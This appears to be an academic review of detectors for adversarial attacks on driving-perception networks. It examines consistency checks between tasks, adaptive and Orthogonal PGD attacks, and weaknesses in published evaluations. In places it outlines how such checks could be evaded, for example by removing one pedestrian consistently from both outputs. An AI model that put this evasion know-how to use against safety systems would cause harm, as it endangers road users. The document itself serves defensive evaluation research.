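| False alarm rate | Lowest possible detection rate | False alarms at 20 images per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | one per second |
| 1% | 90% | one every 5 seconds |
| 0.2% | 50% | one every 25 seconds |
| 0.1% | 0% | one every 50 seconds |

The best pair therefore catches at least 98% of these attacks at the 5% false-alarm rate that Klingner and colleagues used, which is a strong result. At the much lower false-alarm rates a car would need, the AUC doesn't guarantee that the pair catches any attacks, although the real detection rate could still be high. The guarantee is weaker for the other pairs, because an AUC of 0.95 is compatible with catching no attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

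Such gaps between AUC and detection rate occur in practice. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written texts at a 1% false alarm rate.

A better report would use a threshold set on clean images alone. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) did this for image classifiers, allowing at most 5% of clean images to exceed the threshold. It also reported detection separately for attacks that changed the classifier's answer and attacks that failed. Doing the same here would be useful at ε = 1 or 2, where many attacked images probably still give nearly correct boxes.

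### The comparison with RobustDet

Chen and colleagues report detection rates of 99.9% for their check and 19% for RobustDet. But Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, designed RobustDet to keep finding objects when an image is perturbed, and it does not flag attacks. A small additional network estimates whether the image is clean or attacked, and the object detector then adjusts its weights accordingly.

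Chen and colleagues calculated a detection rate for RobustDet by comparing its boxes on attacked images with the true objects and counting the images where the consistency score was above the threshold. The 19% is the share of attacked images on which the hardened network still gave roughly correct boxes. The 99.9% is the share that their own check flagged. The attacked network's boxes were almost all useless, so the check would score close to zero if both defences had to produce correct boxes.

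The standard in Tramèr's proof would be fairer, because it accepts either an alarm or a right answer and counts false alarms as failures. The consistency check would probably still beat RobustDet by a wide margin on these attacks. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it could succeed on up to 95% of images. However, the standard also covers attacks designed to avoid the alarm, so a test with ordinary PGD can only give an upper estimate of the success rate.

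The hardened network also did worse than RobustDet had in its original tests. Dong and colleagues used a different object detector, SSD, and attacked it at ε = 8, half the strength that Chen and colleagues used. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, RobustDet scored 75.4% mAP on clean images and 41.5% under PGD attacks on its classifications. It kept 55% of its clean score under attack, while Chen and colleagues' version kept 31%. On clean images, RobustDet scored 2.1 percentage points lower than ordinary SSD, compared with a loss of 10.4 points in the newer test.

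RobustDet's additional network learns to give different outputs for clean and attacked images, so researchers could turn it into an alarm by setting a threshold on that output, then compare its detection rate directly with that of the consistency check. The check would still be smaller and faster, since its two networks together take up 350 MB and process 20 images per second, while the hardened object detector takes up 643 MB and processes 11.

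### Applying this to depth and segmentation

Chen and colleagues suggest trying depth with semantic segmentation next, which would need a new consistency score. They don't know whether their advice on choosing networks applies to other tasks.

The high agreement between boxes and masks on clean images will be hard to reproduce with depth and segmentation. Boxes and masks describe the same objects, so correct outputs have to match. Correct depth and segmentation maps differ at kerbs and wherever one car hides another, so their agreement score would be lower on clean images and vary more between scenes.

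Testing objects individually may still work better than averaging edges over the image. A check could test whether the depth jumps along the sides and top of each segmented car or person. It would have to leave out the bottom, where tyres and feet touch the road and the depth is continuous. A failed test would show where the outputs conflict, so the planner could treat that place with caution even if the outputs agreed across the rest of the image. The check would also need to look for shapes in the depth map that have no segmented object, because otherwise it would never test a pedestrian missing from the segmentation map. It would still miss a car that the depth map shows at twice its real distance, as long as the car's depth differed clearly from that of its background.

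Results for similar networks are mildly encouraging for depth and segmentation decoders that share an encoder. An attack that spreads through the encoder could still cause errors that don't match, especially if it fills both maps with false shapes. But when Gurulingan and colleagues hid people from a segmentation map, the people often disappeared from the depth map too. Chen and colleagues' main experiments include no comparable attack, because PGD only had to make the outputs wrong. They later attacked both networks at once and rewarded matching errors, which makes an attack harder for the check to detect.

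## Attackers who target both tasks or the check itself

The argument for consistency checks also assumes that an attacker cannot make the outputs agree again while still doing harm. Klingner et al. and Chen et al. each tested this assumption on their own detector. Rewarding the attack for agreement barely changed how often the edge detector raised an alarm, but it clearly increased the agreement between boxes and masks.

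### Attacking depth and segmentation together

Klingner and colleagues first ran a joint attack, using PGD to raise the sum of the depth and segmentation losses. They then made the attack adaptive by also rewarding a low edge consistency loss, which they had also used in training. The reward's weight was 0.01 in one test and 1 in another. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the detector flagged at a 5% false alarm rate. The averages cover all six attack strengths from ε = 1 to ε = 32.

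| PGD attack on | KITTI, ε = 4 | KITTI, ε = 8 | KITTI, average | Cityscapes, ε = 4 | Cityscapes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 31 | 71 | 50.0 | 85 | 71.8 |
| Both tasks | 26 | 74 | 50.5 | 84 | 71.8 |
| Both tasks and the check, weight 0.01 | 28 | 76 | 51.3 | 85 | 71.3 |
| Both tasks and the check, weight 1 | 28 | 77 | 51.3 | 83 | 71.8 |

They write that attacking both tasks "even improves detection" because it damages both outputs badly, but the averages hardly support this. Compared with attacking segmentation alone, attacking both raises detection by half a percentage point on KITTI, or six more alarms in 1,200 attacked images, and not at all on Cityscapes. The joint attack is easier to detect only when compared with the attack on depth alone, which averaged 48.3% and 67.3%.

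Klingner and colleagues' joint attack may have been little more than an attack on segmentation, because the segmentation gradient can dominate when an attacker simply adds the losses. They report only detection rates for this attack, so it is unclear how much it damaged the depth map. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided this imbalance between tasks by balancing them in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of their study of joint attacks. Their balanced attack did the most damage to seven of eight networks on NYUv2.

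### Why the failed adaptive attack is weak evidence

Rewarding edge consistency changed the average detection rates by less than one percentage point. Klingner and colleagues conclude that the detector "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge", though at the end of the paper they say only that such an attacker cannot easily fool it.

Similar claims have often failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and circumvented every one, though almost all had already passed adaptive tests by their inventors. They argue that an attack designed around a defence should nearly always do much better than one that ignores it. If the two do about equally well, the adaptive attack is probably badly designed.

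One of the thirteen defences blends each image with others before classifying it. Its accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defence and about 57% under its inventors' adaptive attack. A better adaptive attack cut accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same classifier scored without the defence. The adaptive attack on the edge detector was even less effective than the inventors' attack on this defence.

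A likely weakness is that the attack minimised something other than what the detector measures. Its loss used class probabilities and small windows, while the detector uses final classes and larger windows. The loss also averaged all three pairs, so an attack could lower it without changing the detector's vote. Tramèr and colleagues found similar mismatches in several evaluations and point out that they can make even a perfect optimiser fail to find a working attack.

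The reward for consistency may also have had little influence on the attack, since the two weights differ by a factor of 100 but gave nearly the same detection rates. SSIM lies between −1 and 1, so the consistency loss cannot exceed 2, while the segmentation loss has no upper limit. The attack may therefore have mostly increased the segmentation loss and done little to keep the outputs consistent. The paper does not give the similarity scores of the attacked images, which would show whether this happened.

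The results may also provide little evidence about agreement between tasks. The detector flags Gaussian noise about as often as FGSM, which suggests it reacts largely to noise in the image. If so, a perturbation of a given strength would still trigger alarms even if it made depth and segmentation agree perfectly.

### Orthogonal PGD

An attack that optimizes a sum of several goals may satisfy the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still gives the right answer. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perturbation waste". Its method, Orthogonal PGD, works on one goal at a time and is designed not to undo progress on the other. In tests on four previously unbroken detectors for image classifiers, it reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0% and each detector's AUC to below 0.5,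 which is worse than guessing. The inventors of one of these detectors had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded against it. Orthogonal PGD succeeded every time under the same limit on the perturbation, with the detector set to a 5% false alarm rate.

Klingner and colleagues tried Orthogonal PGD on their edge detector, which flagged it about as often as ordinary PGD:

| Percentage flagged | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | Average |
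|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, KITTI | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 | 50.0 |
| Orthogonal PGD, KITTI | 6 | 9 | 26 | 62 | 99 | 100 | 50.3 |
| PGD, Cityscapes | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 71.8 |
| Orthogonal PGD, Cityscapes | 11 | 37 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |

They present this as a sign of the detector's strength, since the attack had defeated several others. But Orthogonal PGD relies on the detector's gradient, and the edge detector has no usable gradient because it works with final classes. They write that the attack "implicitly optimizes at fooling our detection method" and that they used its standard settings, but they do not say what replaced the missing gradient. Without a good replacement, Orthogonal PGD would have no information about how to avoid the alarm, and we would expect similar detection rates.

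The KITTI averages also don't show that detection fell from 71% to 62% at ε = 8. An attacker can choose the most effective attack for each image, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting an image as defended only if the defence withstands every attack on it. By that measure, the detector caught at most 62% of KITTI images at ε = 8, and fewer if different attacks went unnoticed on different images.

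### What a convincing test would include

Detectors for image classifiers have often failed once attackers took them into account. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detection methods they examined. One of these flagged 98.5% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than an unprotected classifier required. They also found that testing a detector with the most obvious attack loss often made it look much stronger than it was.

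In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider tests with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence of very limited use. They ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits, and then try as hard as possible to break their own defence. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because those settings were tuned on other defences.

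Work on driving does not always test detectors against attackers who know about them. *AD² (2026)*, which detects attacks that inject false signals into a car's camera, was tested only against attackers unaware of it. Its developers argue that evading it would require very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals. That may be true of the attacks they tested, but someone who can edit the digital image would not need to produce such signals.

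A result from image classification shows that direct attacks can be hard to detect. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check a classifier's answers, using attacks aimed at both networks. When they attacked the second network directly at ε = 8, it caught between 39% and 47% of the perturbations that fooled the classifier, depending on the dataset, with about 5% false alarms. Under a different type of attack, which limited the overall size of the perturbation, it caught less than 3% on two of the three datasets.

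The edge detector was not trained against attacks, yet at ε = 8 it flagged 76% to 77% of adaptive attacks on KITTI and 99% on Cityscapes. The figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and the definitions of ε differ, but the gap is a reason to suspect that the adaptive attack was weak.

A convincing test of a consistency check would report the detection rate, how much harm each attack did, and how well the outputs agreed. Chen and colleagues come closer to this.

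### Making boxes and masks agree

Chen and colleagues ran a joint attack that raised the losses of the object detector and the instance segmentation model together. Their adaptive attack also optimized for similarity between the two networks' outputs.

| Attack | Object detection mAP | Instance segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| Object detection only | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
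| Instance segmentation only | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

The joint attack made the outputs agree more than either single-task attack did, even though it was not rewarded for agreement. Klingner and colleagues expected the opposite from attacking both tasks. If the two networks output the same number of objects, a score of 0.34 means that about a third of the objects match. Some errors evidently coincided, although Chen and colleagues describe the effects on the two tasks as independent. Some may have coincided by chance, since false objects are more likely to overlap when there are many of them.

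The adaptive attack raised the score to 0.52, so roughly half the objects matched, even though object detection kept only 4% of its clean mAP and instance segmentation kept 14%. The attack could therefore severely damage both networks while preserving some agreement between them. An attacker who needed less damage might have been able to get more agreement.

The check's AUC for separating adaptive attacks from clean images fell as the attacks put more weight on making depth and segmentation agree. It was still 0.95 when agreement had a weight of 0.995 and the two task losses shared the remaining 0.005. Chen and colleagues do not report a detection rate for these attacks, and an AUC of 0.95 does not guarantee a useful detection rate at 5% false alarms.

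They also acknowledge that their attack could be improved. It rewarded similarity between the networks' raw proposals, before the networks discard duplicate boxes, while the check counts matches among the final objects. As with the edge detector, the attack optimized a substitute for the score it had to change.

The adaptive results probably do not describe the best pair of networks. The clean scores of 29.8% and 19.8%, and the scores under both single-task attacks, match a different pair: the object detector RetinaNet with a transformer encoder called PVT, and Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 encoder. The pair with the reported 99.9% detection rate uses Faster R-CNN, which scores 30.2% on clean images. The difference between 0.999 and 0.95 therefore does not measure how much the adaptive attack weakened the best pair. The networks in the best pair are more alike, which might make it easier to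 push them towards the same false objects, but Chen and colleagues do not separately report the adaptive attack on that pair.

### When harm and consistency conflict

Klingner and colleagues argue that their adaptive attack failed because damaging the predictions and keeping them consistent with the image are strongly conflicting goals. They add that the predictions change at every step, so an improvement in consistency may disappear at the next one. They also cite the theorem by Mao and colleagues, which does not cover agreement between outputs.

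The explanation is plausible for the attacks they tested, which were meant to make both maps as wrong as possible. It would also apply to an attacker who tried to replace the whole street with a different one. The false depth and segmentation maps could match each other perfectly, but neither would match the edges in the photograph. The protection in that case comes from comparing the outputs with the image, which Chen and colleagues' check doesn't do, so it would accept two maps of the same false street.

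The conflict is much weaker when the attacker wants one specific error. If the attacker removes a pedestrian from both the depth and segmentation maps, the maps still agree with each other and most of the scene stays correct. The pedestrian's outline remains in the photograph, but it covers such a small area that it hardly changes an image-wide score. Errors that leave the edges in place, such as doubling every distance or labelling a van as a bus, don't conflict with an edge check at all.

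Attackers can find a consistency check much easier to fool if they choose a fixed target, as happened with a check for speech recognition. The check transcribed the first half of a recording separately and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. Its inventors had tried three adaptive attacks and found it hard to fool. Tramèr and colleagues chose one false sentence and made both transcripts fit it, which fooled the recogniser and the check every time. The typical change to the recording was only slightly larger than without the check, 46 steps instead of 41 on a scale of 65,536.

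Researchers have also begun to coordinate errors across vision tasks. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao et al., 2025) presents a benchmark for models that perform several tasks on an image in response to text instructions. Agreement between tasks is part of the attacker's goal, because the attack must change one object's class consistently in four tasks and succeeds only if all four are wrong.

The closest example in driving is *BiTAA* (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025), which alters the surface of a 3D car model so that an object detector misses the car while a separate depth network places it nearer or farther away by a chosen amount. The largest target shift was about 10%, so a car 20 metres away would appear at roughly 18 or 22 metres, and the measured shifts closely matched the targets. The attack cut the object detectors' mAP from 74.68% to 15.03%, according to the paper's results table and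 introduction, though one passage gives 6.05%. Zhang, Zhou and Yin also printed the altered surface and stuck it on a 1:30 scale model. In their photographs, the object detector detected the car with lower confidence or labelled it an umbrella, a bicycle or a sink.

BiTAA shows that one perturbation can control errors in two tasks, but Zhang, Zhou and Yin did not test it against a consistency check or design it to make the outputs agree. The attacked car disappears from the detected objects but remains in the depth map, with its depth off by about 10%. A check for shapes in the depth map that have no matching detected object could catch this. An attacker would have to multiply the estimated depth of a car 5 metres away by six to hide it against a background at 30 metres, far more than the shifts tested in the paper.

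Neither Klingner and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested an attack that removes the same pedestrian or car from both outputs. Such an attack would test the premise most directly, because if it succeeded, the two tasks would agree on a dangerous error.
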